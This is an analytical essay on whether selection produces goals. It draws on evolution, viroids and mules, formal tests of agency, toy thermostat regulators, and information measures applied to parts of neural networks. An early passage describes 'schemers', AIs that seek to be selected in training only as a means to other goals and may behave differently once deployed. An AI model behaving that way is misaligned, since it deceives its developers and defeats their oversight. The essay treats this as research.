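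Human beings are the standard example from evolution. Selection favoured people whose genes became more common, but few people care how common their genes are, and some decide not to have children. Before the twentieth century nobody could have aimed to spread particular versions of genes, because nobody knew what genes were. Wanting food, sex and the company of one's family spread them well enough. Hubinger and colleagues offer evolution only as an evocative analogy, but the human case does show that selection can produce an optimizer whose objective differs from what selection favours.

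The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* sorts the possibilities for AI. It considers "cognitive patterns", which are computations in the AI that influence its actions, and asks which of them would cause training to strengthen them. Three kinds would do equally well in a simple model:

- *Fitness-seekers* aim at being selected, or at something close to it such as reward.
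- *Schemers* aim at something else, such as having many paperclips in the distant future, and try to be selected because that will help them get it.
- *Kludges* are combinations of narrower motivations, such as passing the tests in a coding task and pleasing the user, that together produce the behaviour that training rewards.

Only fitness-seekers aim at fitness for its own sake. A follow-up essay, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that all three might behave identically in training and very differently afterwards. It also warns that the model leaves out how an AI's motivations might change when the AI reflects on them, which could matter more than selection.

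The best argument that selection sometimes favours goals is in the original essay. A set of narrow rules works only in the situations it fits. If training keeps presenting new situations, and the AI can already predict what would earn a reward in them, then training will strengthen patterns that pursue something more general. So a history of selection in varied circumstances may be fairly good evidence of goals. According to the same essay, though, training may not be varied enough, in which case a few narrow motivations could suffice.

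But "motivation" in this essay can mean something as small as a tendency to put a closing bracket after an opening one. The essay says that it uses motivations to predict behaviour, without claiming that the AI contains any mechanism shaped like one. Its language therefore fits the second claim, and establishing the third would require further evidence.

### Selected without goals: the viroid

A viroid is a small loop of RNA, usually 250 to 400 letters long, that infects plants. It codes for no proteins, so the plant's enzymes copy it. The copies contain occasional errors, which later copies inherit. Variants that the plant copies faster or that spread more easily to other plants become more common. Viroids therefore meet Lewontin's conditions. They are units of selection unless one requires a unit to supply its own machinery for reproduction.

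Parts of the viroid's sequence have functions on the selected-effects theory. For example, a stretch has the function of attracting the plant's enzymes if earlier copies spread because it did so. A virologist might also find it useful to say that the viroid hijacks the cell. But a viroid has no machinery that represents an outcome or pursues one. If the enzymes stopped copying it, it would not switch to another way of getting copied.

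A defender could attribute the goal to the population instead. When viroids move to a new species of plant, variants that the new host copies better may replace the common ones, and the population keeps multiplying. This looks a little like changing one's behaviour to keep reaching the same outcome. But no molecule has changed what it does. Some variants have left more copies than others, which is selection, so counting this as a goal would make "selection produces goals" true by definition. It would also treat the process of selection as the agent, which Okasha warns against.

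One could restrict the claim to units of selection that behave flexibly, which would exclude the viroid. The restricted claim is much more plausible, but only because flexible behaviour is already close to what having a goal means.

### Goals without being selected: the mule

A mule, the offspring of a male donkey and a female horse, is almost always sterile. It looks for food and avoids danger, and if someone closes the gate to its pasture, it may look for a gap in the fence. Few people would deny that it has goals. But a sterile mule has no offspring to inherit its differences from other mules. If breeders prefer donkeys that sire good mules, they are selecting among donkeys.

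Sterile worker ants were a hard case because they can spread their genes by helping relatives, and a mule might in principle do the same by helping its mother's other foals. A mule sold to someone far away from all its relatives avoids this complication. It can no longer affect how many offspring they have, but it still wants to eat.

The mule's goals surely come from selection on its ancestors. Horses and donkeys that looked for food left more descendants than those that didn't, and the mule inherited its appetite from them. This fits the selected-effects theory well. Buller quotes definitions by Neander and Millikan that depend on what the traits of ancestors did. Neither definition requires the present owner of a trait to reproduce, so a mule's heart has the function of pumping blood just as a horse's does.

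The reply can also cover goals that none of the ancestors had. Suppose the mule learns to lift a latch to get the oats behind a door, though none of its ancestors ever lifted that latch. In Millikan's theory, a thing can get a "derived" proper function from whatever produced it. If the mule's capacity to learn has the function of producing behaviour that gets food, then lifting the latch has the derived function of getting food. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* argues that critics who think the theory can't handle such novelties have misunderstood this part of it.

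But the reply changes the claim. It links having goals to descending from things that selection acted on, which can be true even if selection doesn't act on the mule. If we knew only that an animal had goals, we could reasonably infer that there was selection somewhere in its ancestry, but not that the animal itself is now a unit of selection.

Whether goals require a history of selection depends on what one means by a goal. Millikan considers an exact double of a person that forms by accident when scattered molecules collide in the right arrangement. She holds that the double's heart has no proper function and its actions have no purpose, because it has the wrong history. But an accidental double of the mule would still look for a gap in the fence, so it would have goals in the sense used here. Millikan could fairly answer that nothing so complex has ever arisen by accident, and that in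 the actual world such behaviour is an infallible sign of the right kind of history. Goals are therefore excellent evidence of past selection, but a thing can have been selected without having goals, as the viroid was.

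## What shows that a subsystem has goals, and do individuality scores track it?

When a mule finds the gate closed and looks for a gap in the fence, this change in behaviour is good evidence that it has a goal. Researchers have tried to make this kind of evidence precise enough to use on unfamiliar systems and on parts of systems. Their tests differ in what counts as success, but they all apply to very simple systems, so we can compare the results directly with the individuality scores.

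### Agents against devices

Dennett argues that a system has goals if treating it as having them helps us predict what it will do. In what he calls the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicts what such an agent would do. The physical stance instead predicts behaviour from the laws of physics and what the system is made of. For example, Newton's laws directly explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, which we would still have to explain if we said that the stone wanted to reach the ground.

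Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this into a calculation that compares two families of hypotheses about a record of behaviour. A device hypothesis is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, such as "turn right when there is a wall in front". An agent hypothesis is a goal, and the system is expected to take the best actions for reaching it, with occasional mistakes. Each family starts with a probability of one half, which is updated by Bayes' rule using the observed behaviour. The system counts as an agent if the agent family ends up more probable.

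They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The device hypotheses predicted each move using only the triangle's last move and what was in front of it. The four agent hypotheses each assumed that the triangle was trying to reach a particular balloon. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent hypotheses made its path more than 900 times as likely as the device hypotheses did. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device hypotheses made its path more than 200 million times as likely as the agent hypotheses did. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, still counted as an agent because the balloon was hard to reach.

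Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, raise two objections to this test. If a system can do only a few things, its behaviour already has a very short description, and attributing a goal to the system can't make it much shorter. The test also uses only what the system actually did, so a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe looks like an excellent solution to stopping the water, even though it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

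### Changing what the actions do

The test that Kenton and colleagues propose instead asks whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects. Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. List the variables (the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese), together with the rule that determines each one from the others.
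2. Change one of these rules and keep it changed over many rounds, so that the mouse can learn about it.
3. Check whether the mouse's way of choosing changes. If the cheese is now on the left 90% of the time, the mouse should start going left.
4. Cut the connection between the choice and its effects, and check that the mouse stops adapting.
5. Cut connections further along to find out what the goal is. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means.

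Kenton and colleagues prove that this method identifies every decision and goal correctly if, among other assumptions, agents always choose the best option and find out about each change.

A thermostat fails the test because it would still switch the heater on when the room got cold, even if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together pass, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues think the same is generally true of programs trained by rewards, because the training process adapts to the effects of the program's actions but the finished program usually doesn't.

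The test can also find agents inside a larger system. In a common design for learning programs, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" estimates how much reward each action would bring. The test identifies two agents here, one with the goal of choosing the actions the critic rates highest and one with the goal of estimating rewards accurately. If the list includes fewer variables, the test identifies the whole program as a single agent. In another example, a human and a robot share a goal, and the test wrongly assigns all their decisions to one agent. So the test can detect a goal without showing how many agents have it.

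### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, return to Dennett's idea but replace the choice between agent and device with a score, maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG). In their example, the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can see which. To score the mouse, one first supposes that its goal is to get the cheese. For each possible rate of success, one finds the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so as not to assume anything about the mouse beyond its goal and its competence. The score is how much better the best of these models predicts the mouse than random guessing does:

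MEG = max E[log π(D) − log(1/n)],

where D is the mouse's decision, n is the number of options, π(D) is the probability that a model gives to that decision in the mouse's situation, and the maximum is over the models.

If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best model has the same success rate, and the average logarithm of its predictions is −0.50. For random guessing the average is −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum. These scores use natural logarithms. In bits, they are 0.28 and 1.

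A system scores zero for an outcome it can't affect. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, because the goal of avoiding cheese predicts its behaviour perfectly, though MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such cases a negative sign. The score also falls if the goal is easy to achieve by accident. In one experiment, a program had to cross a grid to reach a goal, and enlarging the goal from one square to four halved the best policy's score, from 37.8 to 18.9. When the algorithm could search for whichever goal fitted best, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. This was because the program always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal limited to those squares predicted its behaviour better than the full goal did.

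The score therefore depends on which outcomes the researcher considers. Any system that follows a fixed rule gets the maximum score if the outcomes are its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in scoring a language model on the text it writes.

### Scrambling what a system knows

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, ask whether a system uses information to stay in existence. They measure its viability, meaning how well it stays in existence, by how narrow a range of states it is likely to be in. They use this measure because only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a bacterium's atoms would make a living bacterium, so a bacterium that could be in almost any state is almost certainly dead.

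The experimenter scrambles the information that the system has about its environment, lets time pass, and measures how much viability the system has lost. Kolchinsky and Wolpert give three examples:

- If someone swaps rocks between fields, they are no more likely to have crumbled a year later.
- If someone moves a hurricane to another place with a warm ocean and a cool atmosphere, it will be in much the same condition an hour later.
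- If someone moves a bird that has hidden food to a random part of the forest, it can't find the food and is more likely to die within a year.

Only the bird depends on what it knows. The experimenter measures how much of that knowledge matters by scrambling as much of it as possible without changing the bird's viability. The information that remains is semantic information. In a simulation, a food-seeker starts in the middle of five locations and has 2.32 bits of information, enough to know which one contains food. It can eat at once if the food is in any of the middle three locations, so it doesn't need to tell these apart, and only 1.37 bits are semantic.

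This test covers one goal, survival, and can miss others. A hunger striker, for example, uses a great deal of information about the world in ways that make survival less likely. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also point out that the scientist chooses the measure of viability, though they hope it may be possible to derive one from the system's own dynamics.

### A memory bit and two regulators

To compare these tests with the individuality scores, imagine a house that a gust of air reaches at every step. Each gust is warm or cold with equal probability and would change the temperature indoors by one degree. An outdoor sensor detects the gust one step before it arrives. The house has a machine that either heats or cools by one degree at each step, and there are three ways to control it:

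- The *memory bit* ignores the sensor and keeps its last setting nine times out of ten.
- The *copying regulator* heats if the sensor has just detected cold air and cools if it has detected warm air, so the temperature never changes.
- The *adjusting regulator* also stores a bit that records whether its "heat" signal really heats or in fact cools, and it uses this bit to choose the right signal. If three gusts in a row get past it, it flips the bit.

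The table gives the individuality scores when the machine works normally. All scores are in bits, and Â is measured one step ahead.

| Controller | A* | A | nC | Â | Adapts if someone reverses the machine? | MEG for a steady temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bit | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 | No | 0 |
| Copying regulator | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No | 1 |
| Adjusting regulator | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 |

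The memory bit has the highest A* and A but fails all four tests. "Usually repeat the last action" predicts its behavior better than any temperature goal does, so it counts as a device. It does the same thing whether its signal heats or cools. It takes in no information about the gusts, so there is none to scramble.

The copying regulator, like any bit that copies a random environment, has an A* and an A of 0 and scores high only on nC. But it has the maximum MEG, because the goal of a steady temperature predicts all its actions. It is probably a borderline case on the test that compares agents with devices, like an ordinary thermostat. Orseau and colleagues report that Dennett considers a thermostat the simplest artefact that can support the intentional stance, and they explain that a thermostat's rule and goal are about equally simple to describe.

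The copying regulator fails the intervention test. If someone reverses the machine, it will heat the house whenever warm air is coming, and each gust will change the temperature by two degrees instead of none. The adjusting regulator responds wrongly in the same way for three gusts, then flips its stored bit and cancels the gusts again. It has changed its behaviour to keep bringing about the same outcome. In their full procedure, Kenton and colleagues would also unplug the machine to check that the regulator stops adapting when its signals have no effect. This regulator would keep flipping its bit, so to pass it would also need a rule to return to the original setting and stop if flipping doesn't help.

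Yet the adjusting regulator has the same A* and A as the copying regulator, because the stored bit never changes as long as nobody touches the machine, and a constant has no entropy. A more capable regulator could store a hundred facts about how its machine works and revise any of them when necessary, but they would add nothing to A* as long as they all stayed correct.

Suppose instead that someone reverses the machine at random on about 1% of steps. The stored bit then also flips about 1% of the time, and taken alone it has an A* of about 0.92. A sticky switch that flips at random 1% of the time has the same A*, so the score reflects how often the bit changes but not whether it changes for a reason.

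Under normal conditions, MEG doesn't distinguish the two regulators either. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score may not hold in new circumstances, and suggest that measuring it under interventions might help, which it does here. If an experimenter reverses the machine in half of a long series of trials and the sensor doesn't indicate which ones, someone who knows only the sensor's reading can't do better than chance, so the copying regulator's MEG falls to 0. The adjusting regulator cancels all but the first few gusts in each trial, so its MEG stays close to 1.

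### Why the scores and the tests come apart

A* measures how well a system's own past predicts it, whereas pursuing a goal often requires doing something different from last time. If we score the memory bit for the goal of keeping its own setting, the best model predicts it correctly 90% of the time, and the bit's MEG is 0.53 bits, the same as its A*. For a bit like this one, A* is goal-directedness towards staying the same. MacDermott and colleagues warn against this sort of target because it consists of the system's own behaviour.

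nC comes closer to measuring goals in these examples. If the copying regulator made the wrong choice 20% of the time, its nC and its MEG would both be 0.28 bits, since both would measure how well the sensor predicts its actions. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also build one version of their theory on transfer entropy, which has the same formula as nC. They regard the part of it that affects viability as a measure of what the system observes.

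Krakauer and colleagues associate nC with environmentally determined individuals, such as vortices. Observation also relies on the information from the environment that nC measures, but a high nC doesn't show that a system has goals. If someone disconnected the copying regulator from its machine, the regulator's nC would still be 1, but its MEG would be 0 because it would no longer affect the temperature.

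Kolchinsky and Wolpert's own test gives a less clear answer for the regulators, because the result depends on what counts as the system. Suppose someone connects each regulator to the sensor of a different house. Each regulator then cancels only half of the gusts, and the temperature wanders. The regulator and house together lose viability, but the copying regulator alone loses none, because its settings are as random as coin tosses both before and after the change. Information about the gusts could help the regulator survive only if its survival depended on the temperature, for example because it broke down in the cold.

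### What happens when an experimenter sets the stored bit

Interventional scores such as Bourrat's Â can register the adjusting regulator's stored bit even when it never changes in normal operation, because the experimenter sets the bit by coin toss, which gives it the entropy it otherwise lacks. The bit still has that value one step later, so Â is 1. Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020), in *A macro agent and its actions*, similarly treat all of a system's previous states as equally likely, including those that never occur in normal operation. They reason that the frequencies of states in a record are available to an outside observer but not to the system itself.

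This improves on A*, but it detects memory rather than adaptation. A faulty regulator that never flipped its stored bit would also have an Â of 1. If the experimenter waits ten steps instead of one, the faulty regulator scores higher than the working one, because Â measures how far the effects of interference last and good regulation removes them. By then the working regulator has corrected the bit if the coin toss set it wrongly, so its state is unrelated to the toss and its Â is 0. The faulty regulator still holds the value set by the toss, so its Â is still 1.

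The best case for Â involves the target a system stores, rather than the means it uses to reach that target. Suppose the regulator has a dial for the desired temperature, and someone turns it from 20 degrees to 23. The dial stays at 23, and the regulator starts to bring the house towards that temperature. A stored target like this would have a high Â over any period. An experimenter might therefore use Â to find places where a system could be storing a goal, but would then have to check whether the system acts on what it stores there, because a disconnected dial would hold its setting just as reliably.

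### Who would deny that the regulator has a goal?

The adjusting regulator barely has a goal in the sense used here, because the only change it can deal with is a reversed machine. If the machine broke down, a person might close the windows or light a fire, whereas the regulator could only flip its bit. Hubinger and colleagues would not call it an optimizer, because it doesn't search through possible actions.

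Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, deny that even sophisticated thermostats are agents, since they merely react. They sort systems into three classes:

- Class I systems react to their present input and have no memory.
- Class II systems have a memory but use it according to fixed rules.
- Class III systems change their own rules as a result of what they have done.

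They argue that only Class III systems can be agents, though being in Class III is not enough. The copying regulator is in Class I. The adjusting regulator seems to be in Class III, because experience changes how it responds to the sensor.

But the line between the second and third classes depends on how we describe the system. The adjusting regulator can be described as following a single fixed rule: send the normal signal if the stored bit is 0, send the opposite signal if it is 1, and flip the bit after three failures. On this description the bit is just a memory, and the regulator is in Class II. Any program that learns can be redescribed in the same way, since it updates its memory according to some procedure. Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, another name for the same design, in Class II.

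MacDermott and colleagues make a similar objection to the intervention test. The test requires the experimenter to separate ordinary variables from the rules that connect them, but Kenton and colleagues don't define what makes something a rule. The location of the cheese, for example, could be a variable that the mouse sees or part of the rule for which actions lead to cheese. The test finds an agent only in the second version, although both describe the same situation. The copying regulator could also pass the test if we treat each gust as a change in how heating affects the temperature, because the regulator would then be adapting to a new rule at every step.

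The test is still useful, but the experimenter has to specify what changed as well as whether the system adapted, because both regulators adapt to gusts and only one adapts to a reversed machine.

### Is some individuality necessary for agency?

Individuality might still be necessary for agency even though it isn't sufficient. Many definitions assume this by starting with an individual and then adding requirements. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017), for example, begins with a "distinguished entity" and adds perception, action and goals. The goal requirement is deliberately weak, since any goals are valid for any agent. The assumption that agents must be individuals is reasonable, because something has to do the perceiving and acting, but it doesn't imply that the entity must score highly on any particular measure of individuality.

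Albantakis and colleagues propose a more demanding requirement, that agents must have causal borders. They look for these borders with integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi developed as a theory of consciousness. The theory's main quantity, Φ, measures how much a system's influence on itself would change if one cut the system into parts at its weakest point. Φ is positive only if every part both affects the rest of the system and is affected by it.

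Albantakis and colleagues use the example of a simulated creature that catches falling blocks of some sizes and avoids others, with 97.7% accuracy. Its brain has two sensors, two motors and three hidden units that all affect one another. The hidden units are the candidate for a system with a border, because the sensors affect them without being affected in return and the motors don't affect the rest of the brain. The researchers also built the same brain out of 72 simple logic gates, and found that Φ was higher when they described it in terms of the larger units than in terms of the gates. So where the analysis finds a border may depend on the scale of the description.

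This requirement would exclude the adjusting regulator. Repeated failures affect its stored bit, but the bit affects the number of failures only through the temperature of the house. The analysis holds everything outside the candidate system fixed, which breaks this loop. The border could be drawn to include the house, but then the regulator alone would not be the agent. This gives someone who finds the intervention test convincing a reason to doubt that Φ is necessary, though a supporter of Φ could reply that the regulator is not much of an agent.

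A weaker requirement is that an agent have some memory of its own, so that its past states affect its later ones. This seems right if the agent has to learn about a change before it can respond. The adjusting regulator, for example, couldn't adapt without its stored bit. But memory isn't necessary if the relevant facts are always visible. A third regulator with an extra sensor that detects at every step whether someone has reversed the machine would adapt at once, without any failures, yet its A*, A and Â would all be 0. The memory can also be outside the system, as when a forgetful person relies on notes on the fridge.

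Kagan and colleagues would say that the third regulator only reacts, and most people would probably agree that it isn't much of an agent. In practice, anything that pursues a goal for long in a partly hidden world needs memory somewhere. If an observer draws the boundary widely enough to include that memory, an interventional score should detect it, but A* might miss it if the memory rarely changes. A low A* is therefore poor evidence that a system has no goals, even if all interesting agents are individuals in some sense.

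### How much depends on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score such as MEG shows how well a system fits the model the observer has chosen, not a property of the system itself.

Their most persuasive argument is about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might be after that piece, any cheese, or anything that relieves hunger. A tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Many such goals may make the same predictions about a given record of behaviour. The experiment with the enlarged goal shows that this is a problem for MEG, since a goal the experimenters hadn't specified fitted the program better than the one they had specified.

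They also argue that the models don't extend well to several agents. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on the other's move and on whether the other is bluffing. The observer then has to assume how the mice reason about each other, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical limitation, but a quantity that is hard to calculate may still be objective.

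Rajcic and Søgaard also object that if there is no cheese, every strategy is equally good, so MEG would count any mouse as directed towards cheese. This seems mistaken, because MEG is zero for every mouse in that case, which means that the mouse's behaviour provides no evidence of the goal. They acknowledge the zero, but point out that it is also the highest score any behaviour could get there. That only shows that no mouse's behaviour could provide evidence of the goal when there is no cheese.

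Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't settle the matter either, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal and part of a goal may lie outside the system. A mouse, for example, might find cheese by looking for something yellow. To support this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This shows that the information can be hard to read from raw weights, but it could still be there. Running each network on examples from both tasks would probably have shown which one it had learned. It is also doubtful whether learning to sort points into two groups amounts to having a goal.

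The tests do depend on assumptions, however, as their designers largely admit. Orseau and colleagues present their definition of agency as relative, since the result depends on which hypotheses the observer starts with and how probable each one is. Kenton and colleagues say that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables are in the model. If the model leaves out the real goal, the test will attribute the goal to whatever directly causes it.

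The observer chooses which outcome, change in circumstances and period of time to consider, but whether the system changes its behaviour in a way that restores the outcome is a matter of fact. Further experiments can also distinguish between goals that fit a single record of behaviour equally well. For example, an experimenter can offer the mouse two kinds of cheese, or feed it first, and can stop testing once the remaining differences no longer matter for the purpose at hand.

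Rajcic and Søgaard are open to this kind of practical use if researchers make their assumptions prominent and apply the measures only where they fit. For the adjusting regulator, researchers can easily state that the outcome is a steady temperature, the change is a reversed machine, and the regulator has ten steps to respond. Anyone who runs the test with those assumptions will get the same result.

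## Can part of a trained neural network be an individual, a unit of selection or an agent?

The regulator in the house had a predefined boundary and time step, but anyone who scores part of a neural network has to choose both. Different choices can change the score from zero to its maximum.

### What counts as the next state?

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To produce each token, the model passes its input through a stack of layers. Developers adjust the model's weights in many small steps during training and then usually freeze them. A model that works as an agent may spread a task over many runs and keep notes in a file between them. The "next state" of a part could therefore be its state at the next layer, token, training step or run.

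If a time step is one layer, most parts have no next state, because a unit in layer 3 computes once per token and layer 4 consists of different units. The residual stream, a list of numbers for each token to which every layer adds its output, does continue from layer to layer. It would probably have a high A*, but all the parts read from it and write to it, so it is more like a shared medium than like one of the parts.

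If a time step is one token, the natural candidates are attention heads, components that look up information from earlier tokens. A head's output at one token may predict its output at the next quite well. But in a transformer, the design behind most language models, information moves forward through the text and up through the layers, never down. A head in layer 5 reads what layers 1 to 4 computed and passes its output only to higher layers. It can influence its next output only by changing which token the model writes, since the model then reads that token as input. If an experimenter keeps the text fixed and changes the head's output at one token, its output at the next stays the same, so its Â is 0, however high its A* is. Like the copying bit, the head is predictable because it follows something else that is predictable, here the text.

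The model of Krakauer and colleagues also assumes that earlier states affect later ones only through the present state. Transformers break this assumption because an attention head can look up a token from a thousand steps ago. A researcher could restore the assumption by counting the stored results for all earlier tokens as part of the present state, but would then have to decide whether those results belong to the candidate or to its environment.

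If a time step is one run of an agent, whatever the agent learns in one run reaches the next through its file of notes, because the activations disappear when a run ends and the frozen weights are the same in every run. If someone swapped the notes of two copies of a model, each copy would probably continue the other's task. An informational individual on this time scale would therefore have to include the file, which isn't part of the network.

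### One model or many models?

The scores also depend on the ensemble, the set of cases over which one calculates the probabilities. Suppose a weight in a frozen model stays at 0.3. Within this model it has no entropy, so its A* is 0. Now suppose the ensemble covers thousands of models that started from different random weights, and that this weight, after rounding, takes each of 256 values equally often. Although the weight itself is unchanged, its A* is then 8 bits, the maximum, because one can predict its value tomorrow exactly from its value today.

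Bourrat's Â is not zero for a frozen weight, just as it was not for the regulator's stored bit, because the weight keeps any value someone gives it. But this is true of every weight and every set of weights, so they all get the highest possible score, whether or not they do anything. Measuring Â during training hardly helps, because a single training step changes most weights only slightly.

Comparing units across models is also difficult, because swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change what the network does. The 17th unit in one model may therefore have the same function as the 40th in another, and a score for "the 17th unit" across models would then combine units with different functions.

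### How many candidates are there?

There are 2ⁿ − 2 ways to split n units into a candidate and its environment. That is 1,048,574 ways for 20 units, and more than 10⁴³ for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

Even this list may leave out the parts that matter, because it puts each unit wholly on one side. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) instead define a subnetwork as a direction in parameter space, meaning a change to many weights at once in fixed proportions. They tested their method on a toy network that compresses five inputs into two hidden units, and it found five subnetworks, one for each input, which is more than dividing up two units could give. Dividing up the weights would have worked here, but Chrisman and colleagues think subnetworks in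 real models probably share weights.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a language model's weights into components and finds that those in the attention layers usually span several heads. A researcher who scores one head at a time may therefore be scoring pieces of several components.

### Synergy among attention heads

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) made the main attempt to apply information measures of this kind to language models, in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*. They treated each token as a time step, while acknowledging that time in a transformer can be interpreted in other ways. They gave models from four families prompts such as correcting a sentence or imagining humans who live underwater, and had them write 100 tokens in response to each. At every token, they recorded the length of each attention head's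 output vector. For each pair of heads, they then estimated how much information the two carry forward only in combination (synergy) and how much is available from either head alone (redundancy).

Heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, and heads in the early and late layers were mostly redundant. Published training snapshots of Pythia-1B showed that this pattern was absent at first and emerged gradually. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads lowered scores on a mathematics test more than adding noise to the most redundant quarter or to random heads. When Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train only half of the heads in a small mathematics model, training the most synergistic half gave the best results. With supervised training, the choice of half made no significant difference.

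These experiments are good evidence that the middle layers do something important. They are weaker evidence that synergy is the reason, because the random heads came from all layers. Comparing synergistic heads with other heads in the same layers would be a fairer test. Vector length is also a crude summary of a head's output, as Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues admit. A head could produce an entirely different vector of the same length, and the record would show no change.

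The results are also limited to pairs. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, explain that a full decomposition is intractable for six or more components because the number of terms grows so fast. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) applies a different measure to triples and finds that all the triples it computed in the first layers of three models were redundant. This fits with the redundancy of early layers but doesn't settle the question for the middle layers. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the pairwise method to both heads and whole layers, so even within this approach researchers don't agree on one kind of part.

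None of these studies tests whether the synergistic core is an individual, since they compare heads with one another and not the core with everything around it. Riedl and Rosas describe a score that comes closer:

Ψ = I(V;V′) − Σ I(Xₖ;V′).

V is some feature of the whole system, V′ is the same feature one step later, and the Xₖ are the parts. The first term is the A* of the feature, and the second subtracts what each part predicts alone. For two unconnected memory bits, with V as the pair of settings, Ψ is 1.06 − 0.53 − 0.53 = 0. So unlike A*, Ψ doesn't increase when unrelated things are grouped together.

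But Ψ has the opposite fault. If the two bits always have the same setting, Ψ is 0.53 − 1.06 = −0.53, although the pair carries as much information forward as one memory bit. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that redundancy can make Ψ negative even when there is synergy. Redundant parts help a system survive damage, so a good measure of individuality probably shouldn't penalise them.

Ψ can also be positive for something larger than a network. Riedl and Rosas report an experiment in which groups of ten language-model agents proposed numbers that had to add up to a hidden target, and the only feedback was "too high" or "too low". The feature was the group's error, and each time step was one round of guesses. Ψ was significantly above zero, so the group was the candidate individual by this criterion.

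### What gradient descent does to a subnetwork

Like the square-root program, gradient descent moves each weight against the slope of the error. That error is measured for the whole network and not for any subnetwork, so a subnetwork's weights change according to how each one affects the whole network's result.

Many developers add weight decay, which also shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. If the fraction is 0.0001, a weight that has no effect on the error falls to 90% of its original size after 1,000 steps, 37% after 10,000 and less than 0.01% after 100,000. A useful weight keeps its size because the gradient counteracts the decay. Useful parts of the network therefore outlast unused ones, which looks a lot like persistence selection.

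*Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports this in small networks that learn modular addition, where 10 o'clock plus 5 hours is 3 o'clock. Such a network can represent numbers as points around a circle. With 59 numbers there are 29 possible circles, each with the numbers in a different order. A network with random weights contains faint traces of all of them, but training typically leaves only three to five. Circles with a stronger trace at the start survived more often, with a correlation of 0.85 between initial strength and survival rate.

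Ding and colleagues also changed the strength of one circle before training. When they made it much stronger than the rest, it survived almost every time, and when they made it much weaker, it rarely did. These interventions provide the kind of evidence that persistence selection requires. The circles are also comparable to one another, so they form a population. There is therefore a reasonable case that persistence selection acts on parts of these networks.

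The analogy with grains on a beach is still imperfect. Feldspar doesn't come back once it has turned to clay, but when Ding and colleagues started a network with only two circles of any strength, training sometimes made one of the others strong again. The circles that remain also depend on each other. A network can't do the sums with only one circle, but has almost no error with three.

In other cases it is hard even to say what makes a part fit. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) studies induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by looking up what came next the last time. It finds that one circuit benefits from a high starting value of a parameter outside that circuit. Another seems to need a strong rival, possibly because that rival holds back a third circuit. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context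 Learning* (2025) likewise describes strategies within a transformer that both compete with and help each other during training. A circuit's success therefore can't be predicted from that circuit alone. This doesn't rule out selection, since an animal's fitness also depends on its neighbours.

### Is training just selection among circuits that already exist?

Some researchers go further and see training as mainly selection. According to *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025), a large network with random weights already contains many useful patterns, and gradient descent strengthens these and weakens the rest. The lottery ticket hypothesis gives this view some support. It holds that a large network contains small subnetworks that can be trained alone, from their original starting weights, to perform about as well as the whole network.

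*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) takes the same view but concedes that gradient descent has no built-in way to generate new variation on top of what it has selected. On this account, training only filters what is already there. But gradient descent also improves what it starts with, turning a faint trace of a circle into a precise one. It does this by calculating which way to move each weight, without producing variants of the circle and keeping the best.

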